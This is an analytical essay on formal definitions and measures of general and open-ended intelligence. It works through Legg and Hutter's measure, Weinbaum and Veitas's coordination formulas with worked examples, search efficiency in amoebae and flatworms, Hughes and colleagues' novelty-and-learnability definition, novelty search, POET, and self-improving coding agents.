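Two mathematical papers generalize this idea. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) considers an agent's *dual*, which behaves as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. In the example, the dual of the successful agent would score −18. The paper shows that Legg and Hutter's measure can treat rewards and punishments symmetrically with a suitable reference machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that a measure of this kind gives every agent's dual the opposite of that agent's score if and only if it gives zero to every agent that would act the same after a swap of rewards and punishments. Under such a measure, an agent that ignores rewards scores zero, while one that uses them well can score far above zero.

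This works only if environments have some regularity. If a coin toss before every press decided which button was good, no strategy would beat any other on average. Legg and Hutter meet this condition by giving simple environments more weight.

The charge of absurdity therefore fails, but part of the original criticism still holds. The agent in the two rooms never has to work out what is worth wanting, because somebody has already connected the buttons to a score.

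### Environments that contain other agents

Weinbaum and Veitas also say that the usual model excludes environments that contain other intelligent agents, because nobody can infer how such agents will respond without knowing something about their goals. As stated, this is mistaken, because an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense is a rule that can take into account everything the agent has done so far. It could include a poker player who notices when the agent bluffs and adjusts. The agent doesn't need to know the other player's goals in advance, because it can learn to predict what the player does.

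The model excludes opponents as powerful as AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, because no computer can simulate them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) filled this gap. An agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give some probability to what the other agents are really doing. Without that, the agent may never learn to predict them.

An agent that plans perfectly against a set of opponents usually has to be more powerful than any of them, so it doesn't belong to the set. Leike and colleagues give a small example in which the agent does belong. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each assumes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until betrayed, and defect from then on. The best reply to that assumption is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs allow for what the other does.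 If the players also consider it possible that the other copies their last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider possible.

Leike and colleagues solved the problem for a very large set of strategies with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to print a 1, even if the program consults the same device. A program could be written to check which output it is more likely to give and then give the other one, which would cause a paradox if the oracle's answer were fixed. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random, so that both outputs are equally likely. With such an oracle, there is a set that contains every strategy a computer could follow and the best replies to any mixture of them. The oracle is not computable, but a program can approximate it more and more closely.

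Agents in this set do not automatically learn to play well. In *matching pennies*, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe a case in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds, although either could win every round by adapting to the other. Neither changes strategy because their initial beliefs make any change look disastrous, as in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. Agents avoid this problem if they use *Thompson sampling*, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. The probability that each is playing almost as well as it can against the others then approaches 1. A later paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025),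 also studies players who know only that their game belongs to some large class.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) dealt with the fixed boundary three years before Weinbaum and Veitas criticized it. The paper describes an agent that is part of its environment, which stores the agent's program, runs it and can alter or destroy it. In one example, the world is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and the agent is a patch of the grid that must protect a pattern, its "heart", from moving shapes that could break it. Orseau and Ring note that after the first step, the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear". They say their framework makes it possible to ask where an agent ends and what it means for one to die.

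*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, goes further by having agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own next action as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays against an exact copy of itself, it can conclude that the copy will cooperate if it does, so both cooperate. An agent that treated its choice as separate from the rest of the world would defect.

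This work answers much of the criticism by extending the goal-directed approach to include other agents of equal power and blurred boundaries between agent and environment. But the goals still come from outside the agent. In Leike and colleagues' model, the environment gives each player a reward, and in Orseau and Ring's, someone chooses what to value and how long the first program may be. Weinbaum and Veitas were also interested in agents whose goals take shape as they interact, which none of these models includes.

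### Is evolution intelligent?

Weinbaum and Veitas say that evolution deserves the name "General Intelligence" more than anything else. Evolution produced eyes, wings and immune systems, which solve problems that nobody had stated. We can only work out what each problem was by looking at its solution. If an engineer had produced the first eye, we would call the engineer intelligent.

But a process can produce intelligent things without being intelligent, just as a clock factory doesn't have to be able to tell the time. Evolution also works largely by trying enormous numbers of variations and keeping those that survive, and Legg and Hutter specifically wanted to avoid giving much credit for this kind of blind search. Weinbaum and Veitas would answer that evolution is not one agent searching a fixed set of options, since each new species changes the problems the others face. That is true, and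 it makes evolution more interesting than blind guessing, but it doesn't show that "intelligence" is the best word for it.

Evolution only partly fits their own definition. Single cells joined to form bodies, and solitary insects gave rise to colonies. Both are good examples of growing coordination. But cave fish that lose their eyes over many generations are evolving too, and it is hard to see what has become more coordinated.

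Weinbaum and Veitas say that galaxies, rivers, buildings and wars also have some intelligence, though mostly a limited kind. Carnap allowed a new concept to depart from everyday usage if it helps people discover more, as the zoologists' concept of fish did. Calling a river slightly intelligent doesn't yet tell us anything new about rivers. It would be clearer to call the general process individuation, as Simondon did, and to keep "intelligence" for cases where that process produces something that can learn or solve problems.

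*A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency in living things, uses terms more carefully. It separates four conditions: a system rebuilds the parts that keep it going, acts in ways that favour its survival, adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation, and reconstructs the norms that define survival for it. Only the last condition is open-endedness. One could then say that a bacterium meets some of these conditions without deciding whether it is intelligent.

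### Do habits bring a goal back?

According to Weinbaum and Veitas, a loose cluster of agents becomes a lasting individual only if agents that are already coordinated tend to interact more. They call this *habit-forming* and admit that without it there would be no coordination, only disorder. In a footnote, they describe it as a sign of a bias in the world towards order. A reader might suspect that they have replaced the goal of earning reward with the goal of becoming orderly.

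A tendency is not necessarily a goal, however. Water tends to run downhill, but it doesn't look for another route if someone builds a dam. Similarly, the rule that neurons which fire together strengthen their connection refers only to what has just happened, not to any result the brain should reach. Abel and colleagues note that one can describe any system as if it had a goal, even a rock that "wants" to roll down a hill, so such a description alone proves little. By this standard, the first habits don't involve a goal.

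Goals are harder to avoid once a system maintains itself. The village that finds a new mechanic when its smith leaves reaches the same result by another route, which the water doesn't do. *A Matter of Time* counts a bias towards staying viable as goal-directedness. Weinbaum and Veitas can accept this, because they deny only that goals come first. But they have to explain whether the tendency to form habits comes first, and their account is inconsistent. They add this tendency to their model as a missing ingredient that lets boundaries last, but later say that it is a product of individuation.

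In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Goertzel gives a sympathetic reading that moves closer to goals. Goertzel describes open-ended intelligence as the ability to survive as a distinct individual and to become something beyond what one currently is, and suggests that a system's other goals usually serve these two. An observer can often say afterwards what such a system was pursuing, but generally can't predict what it will pursue after its next transformation. Goertzel concludes that a machine devoted to covering the universe with paperclips would not be a general intelligence but something more like an atom bomb, since success would destroy it as an individual. Häggström, by contrast, could call such a machine highly intelligent if it was good at making paperclips.

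Survival and self-transformation can conflict, and Goertzel doesn't say in his description how much of one to give up for the other. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly seems to achieve both, but a company that sells all its factories and becomes a bank may or may not have survived.

The definition's wording also sets a standard, because "progressively higher levels of coordination" favors groups that become more coordinated over groups that become less so. An army that breaks up into independent farmers has become less coordinated, even if every soldier is better off and solves more problems than before. Coordination may never have been the soldiers' goal, but anyone who uses the definition to judge them has already decided that more coordination means more intelligence.

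## Whether coordination can be measured

Weinbaum and Veitas define one group as more intelligent than another if its members are better coordinated, so comparing groups requires a way to measure coordination. As a first step, their appendices contain some formulas adapted from Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman's work on how different parts of the brain act together.

### Shared information

The formulas start from *entropy*, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something's state, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two separate fair coins have 2 bits together, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The *mutual information* between two agents is how much knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

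MI(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Suppose two people each vote yes or no with equal probability, so each vote has 1 bit of entropy. If they vote independently, their joint entropy is 2 bits and their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If the second always copies the first, their joint entropy is 1 bit and their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

The *integration* of a population P extends this to any number of agents. It adds up the entropies of the individual agents, p₁, p₂ and so on, and subtracts the entropy of the whole group:

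I(P) = Σ H(pᵢ) − H(P)

The *cluster index* compares the integration inside a subset X with the information that X shares with everyone else:

CI(X) = I(X) / MI(X, P − X)

Suppose Anna and Ben always vote alike, Carla and Dan always vote alike, and the two couples agree three times out of four. Anna and Ben have an integration of 1 bit and share about 0.19 bits with the other couple, so their cluster index is about 5.3. Weinbaum and Veitas treat a value well above 1 as the sign of a distinct cluster.

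Their 2014 paper uses the index to find agents' boundaries. A computer would calculate the index for every subset of the population, pick the most distinct subset, and repeat as the group changes, so that the boundary can move. This partly answers their complaint that Legg and Hutter take the agent's boundary for granted. But someone still has to list the smaller agents and their possible states before the calculation starts.

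The index can also be high just because a group is large. If 100 agents all copy one bit, any 99 of them have an integration of 98 bits and share 1 bit with the agent left out. Their cluster index is 98, although the last agent is exactly like the others. Weinbaum and Veitas warn in a footnote that their simplified formulas don't account for differences in size.

### Four agents

A crowd of identical copies is highly integrated but can't do much. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore add *operational complexity*, which is meant to reflect how many different things a group can do. One splits the group in two in every possible way, averages the mutual information between the halves for each size of split, and adds up the averages:

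OC(P) = Σ (average MI(X, P − X) over all subsets X of k agents), for k = 1 to M/2

M is the number of agents. With four agents, A to D, k = 1 means separating one agent from the other three, and k = 2 means splitting the group into two pairs. Suppose each agent shows heads or tails with equal probability.

If all four are independent, the sum of their separate entropies and their joint entropy are both 4 bits, so I = 4 − 4 = 0. No part carries information about any other part, so both averages are 0 and OC = 0.

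If all four copy the same coin, the whole group has an entropy of 1 bit, so I = 4 − 1 = 3. Each side of any split also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information between the sides is always 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and OC = 1 + 1 = 2.

In the third group, A and B copy one coin while C and D copy another. The joint entropy is 2 bits, so I = 4 − 2 = 2. Any single agent shares 1 bit with the other three, because its partner is among them. Two of the six ways to choose two agents keep the pairs together (AB and CD), so the halves share nothing. The other four separate both pairs, so the halves share 2 bits. The average is (2 × 0 + 4 × 2) / 6 = 4/3, so OC = 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

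| Group | I | Average for k = 1 | Average for k = 2 | OC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All copies | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 7/3 |

The first row contradicts the paper's own text. Weinbaum and Veitas write that independent agents have the highest operational complexity, and that a group of them is unintelligent only because it lacks integration. But their formula gives such a group the lowest possible score. This also applies to larger groups, because the formula is almost the same as Tononi, Sporns and Edelman's *neural complexity*. In *A probabilistic study of neural complexity*, Buzzi and Zambotti (2009) prove that neural complexity is zero if and only if all the parts are independent.

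The slip probably came from reasoning in the 2014 paper, where Weinbaum and Veitas argue that independent agents would have the highest complexity because their entropy is as high as it can be. Independent agents do have maximum entropy, but the formula that follows averages mutual information.

### What the formula gets right

The formula arguably fits coordination better than the description does. According to *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, the original measure is low when everything is independent or everything is synchronized, and highest somewhere in between. That is close to what Weinbaum and Veitas mean by coordination, in which agents affect each other but stay distinct.

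The measure can also detect subtler connections. In a fourth group, A and B toss separate coins, C shows heads only if those two coins match, and D copies A. Integration is 2 bits, the same as for the two separate pairs, but operational complexity rises to 8/3 because every way of splitting this group into two pairs breaks some connection.

The contrast with copying is sharper in large groups. With 100 agents, OC is 50 if they are all copies and about 854 if they form fifty separate pairs. The low score for copies seems right, but fifty unconnected pairs are not a well-coordinated group of 100. A high score can come from adding up many small connections, so one would first have to check that the agents belong together.

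OC needs a further correction before it can be used to compare groups of different sizes. A single pair has an OC of 1, but two unconnected pairs score 7/3, more than twice as much. Buzzi and Zambotti remove this effect by including splits of every size and dividing by the number of agents plus one. One pair then scores 1/3, and two unconnected pairs score 2/3.

They also prove that the highest possible score grows in proportion to the size of the group, but more slowly if any agents could swap places without changing the group's overall statistics. A large group can therefore come close to the maximum only if its members have different roles or connections. This fits Weinbaum and Veitas's insistence that the agents be heterogeneous.

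### The missing function

Weinbaum and Veitas combine integration and operational complexity into a single measure of open-ended intelligence at time t:

Intₜ(P) = F(Iₜ(P), OCₜ(P))

They never say what F is, only that it should balance the two. The obvious candidates give an awkward result for groups of four:

| Group | I + OC | I × OC |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 |
| All copies | 5 | 6 |
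| Two separate pairs | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Two coins, a comparison and a copy | 4.67 | 5.33 |

Both rank the four copies first, though Weinbaum and Veitas call such a group redundant. Squaring OC before multiplying would rank the last group first. Until someone chooses F, the measure can show which of two groups is more intelligent only if one group scores higher on both quantities and F always increases with each.

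Using the group's entropy for operational complexity would instead make the formula match the text. The independent agents would then score 4, the copies 1 and the other two groups 2 each. Multiplying by integration gives 0, 3, 4 and 4, which ranks the copies more sensibly. But two unconnected pairs would get the same score as four agents who are all linked. Keeping the formula and dropping F seems simpler, since operational complexity already falls at both extremes.

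### The cost of counting

The number of ways to split N agents into two groups is 2^(N−1) − 1. That is 7 for four agents, 524,287 for 20 and about 537 million for 30. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016), which discusses a related measure, says this growth seriously limits calculations beyond about 15 to 20 elements.

Better software has raised the limit slightly. *THOI* (2025) describes a program that calculated another measure of group interaction for every combination of 3 to 30 variables, over a billion of them, in 5.8 hours. An older toolbox could handle at most 20 variables. But each additional variable doubles the number of combinations, so at the same speed 40 variables would take about eight months, and the calculation is far from feasible for a beehive or a city.

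Sampling could help here, as it did when Legg and Veness drew environments at random. Buzzi and Zambotti note that neural complexity is an expected value over random splits, where the split size is chosen at random first and then a split of that size. An examiner could therefore estimate the score from a few thousand splits.

Getting enough observations is harder. Thirty agents with two states each have over a billion joint states, most of which nobody will see. Too little data also makes unrelated agents look coordinated. Suppose four people toss coins independently for eight rounds, and each gets four heads. The record contains at most eight different combinations, so the estimated joint entropy can't exceed 3 bits. The estimated integration is therefore at least 1 bit, although the true figure is zero. Buzzi and Zambotti say that reliable estimates may require prior assumptions about the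 system.

### What shared information leaves out

Two radios tuned to the same station share a lot of information without affecting each other. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that their measure doesn't necessarily show mutual influence, which they consider essential for stable patterns to develop. To test for mutual influence, an observer would usually have to intervene, for example by changing what one agent does and seeing whether the others respond.

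They also admit that shared information does not capture meaning. A surgeon's yes-or-no answer about an operation and a colleague's yes-or-no answer about coffee each carry 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. They suggest that this may not matter much for neurons, but that a measure for human decision makers would have to include what difference a signal makes to the people who receive it. They want a separate measure of how stable a group is once it has formed, and say it isn't clear that individuation, the process by which distinct things form, can be quantified in general.

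Weinbaum and Veitas also admit that open-ended intelligence is difficult to harness because its final products seem inherently unpredictable. This is a serious drawback for an engineer, but it doesn't rule out measurement, just as meteorologists can measure today's rainfall without being able to predict next month's.

### A simulated market

Veitas took up the unfinished task of simulation in the 2019 thesis. The model consists of independent programs, called *actors*, that send each other messages and work on a shared network of data. They cooperate by *stigmergy*, coordinating through changes they make to their surroundings, as ants do with scent trails.

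The test case, OfferNets, is a market without a central organizer, in which the programs search for chains and cycles of exchange. For example, one person might have a bicycle and want a guitar, a second might have a guitar and want a camera, and a third might have a camera and want a bicycle. No two of them can swap directly, but all three can trade in a circle. Veitas compared centralized and decentralized search methods and examined how search depth and the network's layout and size affected them.

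These experiments implement part of the philosophy in working software, but they still don't provide a measure of coordination. Search time shows how well the programs do a job that Veitas gave them, and a fast central search could take less time with less coordination among the participants. The thesis itself describes the wider project of designing an intelligent system as "an iterative process without a clear success criterion".

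### A limit on closed groups

A more recent attempt, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), starts from logic. It distinguishes questions that a system hasn't answered yet, which more reasoning may settle, from questions that it can never answer with its existing rules, which require new ones.

Euclid's axioms other than the parallel postulate don't determine whether exactly one parallel to a line passes through a point outside it. Assuming that exactly one does gives ordinary flat geometry, and assuming otherwise gives a curved one. The original axioms give no reason to choose one over the other. Both extensions keep all the earlier theorems and settle the question, so both meet the two conditions for a successful step set by Hegelich and colleagues, who regard this surplus of possible meanings as the raw material of open-ended intelligence.

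They also use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, to argue that a system with fixed rules and a fixed starting point can't keep generating new information. Suppose a program with no randomness is a million bits long and runs for a trillion steps. Anyone can reproduce its whole history from the program and the number of steps, and that number takes only about 40 bits to write down. The history therefore contains little more than a million bits of information, however surprising it looks.

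Joining several such systems doesn't remove the limit. A thousand programs of that length still have a joint description of about a billion bits, however long they interact. In a closed population with fixed rules, new layers may keep forming, but the information in their history will hardly grow. This bears on Weinbaum and Veitas's claim that open-ended intelligence can in theory grow without limit.

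Hegelich and colleagues conclude that further growth requires a lasting external memory that preserves both what the agents found and how they found it. Memory may be necessary, but it can't be enough. If it contains only what the agents have written, the agents and their memory together are another fixed system. Growth also requires new input from outside, such as observations or chance events.

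The limit is also a poor guide to intelligence. A program that records coin tosses gains a bit of irreducible information with every toss, while one that proves theorems from fixed axioms gains almost none. The theory also doesn't give a practical score, because nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. According to the theory, a group's capacity to produce new ideas depends on a familiar balance, in which members overlap enough to learn from each other and differ enough to have something to learn.

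### Search efficiency in amoebae and flatworms

The biologist Michael Levin and a co-author have produced actual figures for living things by measuring something else. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define intelligence as *search efficiency*, K, which compares the cost of finding a solution blindly with what the organism actually spends:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost to the organism)

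A K of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times as efficient. Before calculating K, one must define a *problem space*: the possible states, including those that count as solutions, the available moves and the resources each one uses, which moves are physically impossible, a way to evaluate states, and how far ahead the organism can look. The same constraints must apply to the blind searcher.

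Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food about ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, away. They estimate from measurements of how amoebae wander at random that a blind search would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. An amoeba that follows the trail needs about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient and gives a K of about 2.2. A different standard formula for random movement would halve the blind search time and lower K by 0.3.

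The second example is stranger. Barium chloride makes the heads of most planarian flatworms disintegrate within three days. If the worms stay in the solution, they grow new heads that tolerate it, which takes 37 days in all. About 2,700 genes are more or less active in the new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm needs to change the right ten of these, which leaves about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. Dividing by 37 days gives a ratio of roughly 10²¹, so K is about 21. (One sentence in the paper calls this a ten-billion-fold saving, which is far less than its own figures imply.)

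Chis-Ciure and Levin describe their assumptions as conservative, but the flatworm's score depends heavily on the hypothetical figure of ten genes. If five genes were enough, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6. If a thousand of the combinations worked instead of one, K would fall by about 3. The amoeba's figure is much more trustworthy because it rests on measured movements.

Even a reliable K is hard to compare across problems. If the food is ten times as far away and the amoeba moves at the same speed, the amoeba needs ten times as long to reach it, but a blind search needs a hundred times as long. K therefore rises from about 2.2 to 3.2, although the amoeba is no cleverer. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K adjusts automatically for the difficulty of the task, but in this example it increases with distance. Their point that K has meaning only relative to a stated problem space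 is more convincing. The flatworm's 21 and the amoeba's 2 therefore don't show which organism is more intelligent overall.

They also hope to add up K across the parts and layers of an organism to see where its intelligence lies. This works if the savings multiply. It doesn't work for two tasks done one after the other, because their times add up. If each task would take 1,000 seconds blindly and takes the organism 10, the ratio is 100 and each has a K of 2. The whole job takes 20 seconds instead of 2,000, which is the same ratio, so its K is also 2, not 4.

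K also credits an organism with whatever evolution built into it, which Chollet would count among its priors and divide out. But K can score a group without anyone working out how its members depend on one another. A great many cells together build the flatworm's new head, and calculating K requires only the time they took and an estimate of how long blind search would take.

This is possible because the experimenters set the problem. They put the barium in the water, so they knew what would count as a solution. Nobody could have defined such a problem space for the first eye before eyes existed, and Weinbaum and Veitas wanted a definition without goals for cases like that.

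## Open-endedness as novelty that an observer can learn

Another way to study a process that has no stated goal is to see whether its results keep surprising an observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. The paper, from Google DeepMind, argues that an AI would need open-endedness to outperform people at a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't equate open-endedness with intelligence.

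### Two conditions

A *system* produces a sequence of *artifacts*, which can be anything from scientific papers to strategies for a game. An *observer*, who may be a person or a program, predicts later artifacts from the ones so far. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

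Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t,T′) > ℓ(t,T)

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′,T) < ℓ(t,T)

A sequence is novel if, however far ahead the observer looks, some later artifact is even harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always makes any given artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads the papers of a research lab. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but the earlier papers help with the later ones. With made-up numbers, the student's errors might look like this:

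| Papers read | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The errors grow along each row, as novelty requires, and shrink down each column, as learnability requires. The errors in a row could sometimes fall, provided a larger error always came later.

The observer also chooses how to measure errors, which determines what counts as interesting. The student, for example, will probably ignore a paper's font and concentrate on its methods. But the observer must make this choice without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent more interesting ones and credit the system with them.

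### Noise, fixed data and AlphaGo

A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition. The observer gradually learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and then the thousandth frame is no harder to predict than the next one. If someone keeps switching the television to random, unrelated channels, the observer may keep seeing new things, but this fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help to predict the later ones. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) had required only that something new to the observer always eventually appears, which the random channels could satisfy.

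A language model trained on a fixed dataset fails to be open-ended for the same reason as the static, at least for an observer who can learn the patterns in the data. Hughes and colleagues concluded this about the models of 2024, with two reservations. Developers periodically retrain models on new data, including records of the models' own conversations, so the data aren't really fixed. A model can also recombine ideas from its prompt, which could in principle be open-ended if something outside the model checks the results. Both reservations matter more now that developers can train models on puzzles the models have invented and solved themselves.

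AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets this definition. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it developed during training. It won with moves that professionals would rarely have chosen, and people who studied those moves improved their results against it. Later versions could still beat those people. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended but narrow, because playing Go against itself will not lead it to discoveries in science.

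A system can be open-ended in this sense and still pursue a goal, because the definition refers only to the artifacts and the observer's errors. AlphaGo counts as open-ended, though its goal was always to win at Go.

### Searching for novelty instead of a goal

The idea of pursuing novelty for its own sake comes from evolutionary computing, in which a computer repeatedly copies and alters the best candidates in a population, usually those closest to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that selecting for closeness to a goal can lead a search into a dead end. To escape a woven finger trap, for example, people have to push their fingers further in before they can get them out. A search that rewarded only outward movement would never find this solution.

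Their alternative, *novelty search*, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the others. A candidate's score is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier novel candidates. Suppose k is 2 and three robots have stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres from a wall. A new robot that stops at 4 metres is 1 and 2 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5. One that stops at 10 metres scores 7.5, so the search is more likely to breed from it.

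Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. One search rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, another for stopping somewhere new, and a third chose robots at random. The harder maze had dead ends that led temptingly close to the goal. The table shows how many of 40 runs solved each maze:

| Reward | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
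| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| None (random choice) | 21 | 4 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, compared with 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness.

When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always reach a new place by wandering outside the maze. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 successes.

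The description of behaviour also mattered. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped, which suits the task of reaching a place. When they used only its final distance from the goal, so that places far apart in the maze could count as the same, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Although the search had no goal, someone still had to decide which differences counted, just as Hughes and colleagues' observer has to choose how to measure errors.

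### Inventing problems along with their solvers

Lehman and Stanley's robots all faced a maze that people had designed. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that creates problems as well as solving them. POET starts with a flat course and a simulated two-legged walker, then repeats three steps. First, it makes new courses by randomly adding or changing gaps, stumps and rough ground in existing ones, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, with a preference for unusual ones. Second, it trains a separate walker on each course. Third, it tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if one from another course does better.

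A walker solved a course if it reached the end with at least 230 points. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three hard courses that POET had generated and solved, the best scores in five attempts at each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling.

Exchanging walkers between courses made a large difference. One walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground in a crouch. POET placed a copy on a new course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the copy back to the flat course. After further training it scored 349 there, while the original crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched off these exchanges, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

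Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended. Its random changes produce unpredictable courses, but each change is small, so knowing a course's ancestors helps an observer predict its features. However, POET can vary only a few features of the ground, so novelty will run out once the walkers can handle every possible terrain. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which introduced its successor, describes the original as still having difficulty balancing creativity and optimization. POET also scores walkers by the same rule on every course, mainly for moving forward.

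### Does general intelligence need exploration?

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue more broadly for searching beyond fixed problems. For a given set of tasks, they call system A more general than system B if A performs well enough on more of them and at least matches B on every task that B can do. They equate general intelligence with continually becoming more general, and claim that it arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration supports it. Such exploration keeps looking for new tasks and data at the edge of what the system can do.

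The main example is a virtual assistant that answers questions, buys products and books taxis. If its developers train it only once, it will fall behind as events, products and words change. Training it in a simulator doesn't solve this, because a simulator contains only the kinds of situation its designers allowed for.

One direction of the "if and only if" is almost true by definition, since a system that keeps finding and mastering new tasks, and forgets nothing, will keep becoming more general. The other direction, that a system can't keep becoming more general without exploration, is more informative, but it doesn't require the system itself to explore. The assistant could keep improving on new data that people collect for it. Jiang and colleagues allow for this, since they also discuss what data a designer should collect next. The argument therefore shows that somebody has to explore,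 but not that exploring has to be part of the assistant's own intelligence.

They also say that a system that keeps improving will eventually overtake any system that doesn't. This doesn't follow from their definition. An assistant that learns a new language every month but never learns chess will never be more general than a chess program, because it can't match the program at chess.

Hughes and colleagues accept that a dataset sufficient for superhuman intelligence could exist in principle. They doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because producing things that surprise and teach an observer requires responding to what that observer has already seen. Their claim that open-endedness is essential also depends on counting discovery among the tasks, since a machine could beat everyone at every existing exam and game without producing anything new.

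### Programs that improve their own code

Several recent systems apply these ideas to software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a language model with some simple tools. The agent changes its own code to make a new agent, which takes a programming test. Every agent that can still edit code goes into an archive and can become a parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but even low-scoring agents have some chance.

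Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent, although the underlying language model never changed. The improvements included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and picking the best. Two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only the current best agent would have discarded them.

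The benchmark score still guided the whole process, and the agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could let the tasks evolve too, "as in true open-ended processes".

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the instructions for self-improvement came from a fixed procedure. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code that agents can rewrite, and they also tested agents on tasks other than programming. In one task, agents designed reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on rules for walking forward, then were tested on rules for making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The median test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, and the agents almost always found rules that taught the robot to jump rather than just stand tall. Without an archive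 of earlier agents, the median was only 0.116.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems like this "fully open-ended". *Hyperagents* is more cautious and states that it hasn't shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Its tasks, scoring and underlying models were fixed, as was the choice of parents in the main experiments.

Other systems still use scores but change what they score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its whole line of descendants. Hughes and colleagues discuss FunSearch, an earlier system that evolves programs. These programs have produced new results in pure mathematics, but a person first has to supply a function that scores them.

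In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a language model watches a simulation of lifelike patterns and proposes what they should turn into next, so the target keeps changing. The paper's open-endedness score measures how visually novel each image is compared with earlier ones. It doesn't measure learnability, the other half of Hughes and colleagues' definition, so a television switching between random channels might score well.

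A fixed scoring function doesn't disqualify any of these systems under that definition, since AlphaGo had one too. But novelty may stop once the score reaches its maximum. Hughes and colleagues similarly note that a program whose objective is to pass a Turing test needn't produce anything new once it has passed. The rising scores of self-improving coding agents measure how well the agents work, not how well an observer can predict the next one, so they don't show whether these systems are open-ended.

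### The choice of observer

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to illustrate why the observer matters. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never learn the principles behind them, while a superintelligent alien could understand them but might find nothing new. The system is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering. Similarly, an average Go player will eventually stop learning from AlphaGo's successors, while an expert can keep learning from them for longer.

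*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this definition but notes that relying on an observer introduces subjectivity. Hughes and colleagues argue that the question becomes objective once someone names the observer. Researchers can then ask people to predict a system's output, use a language model as the judge, or train a program on the artifacts and record its errors.

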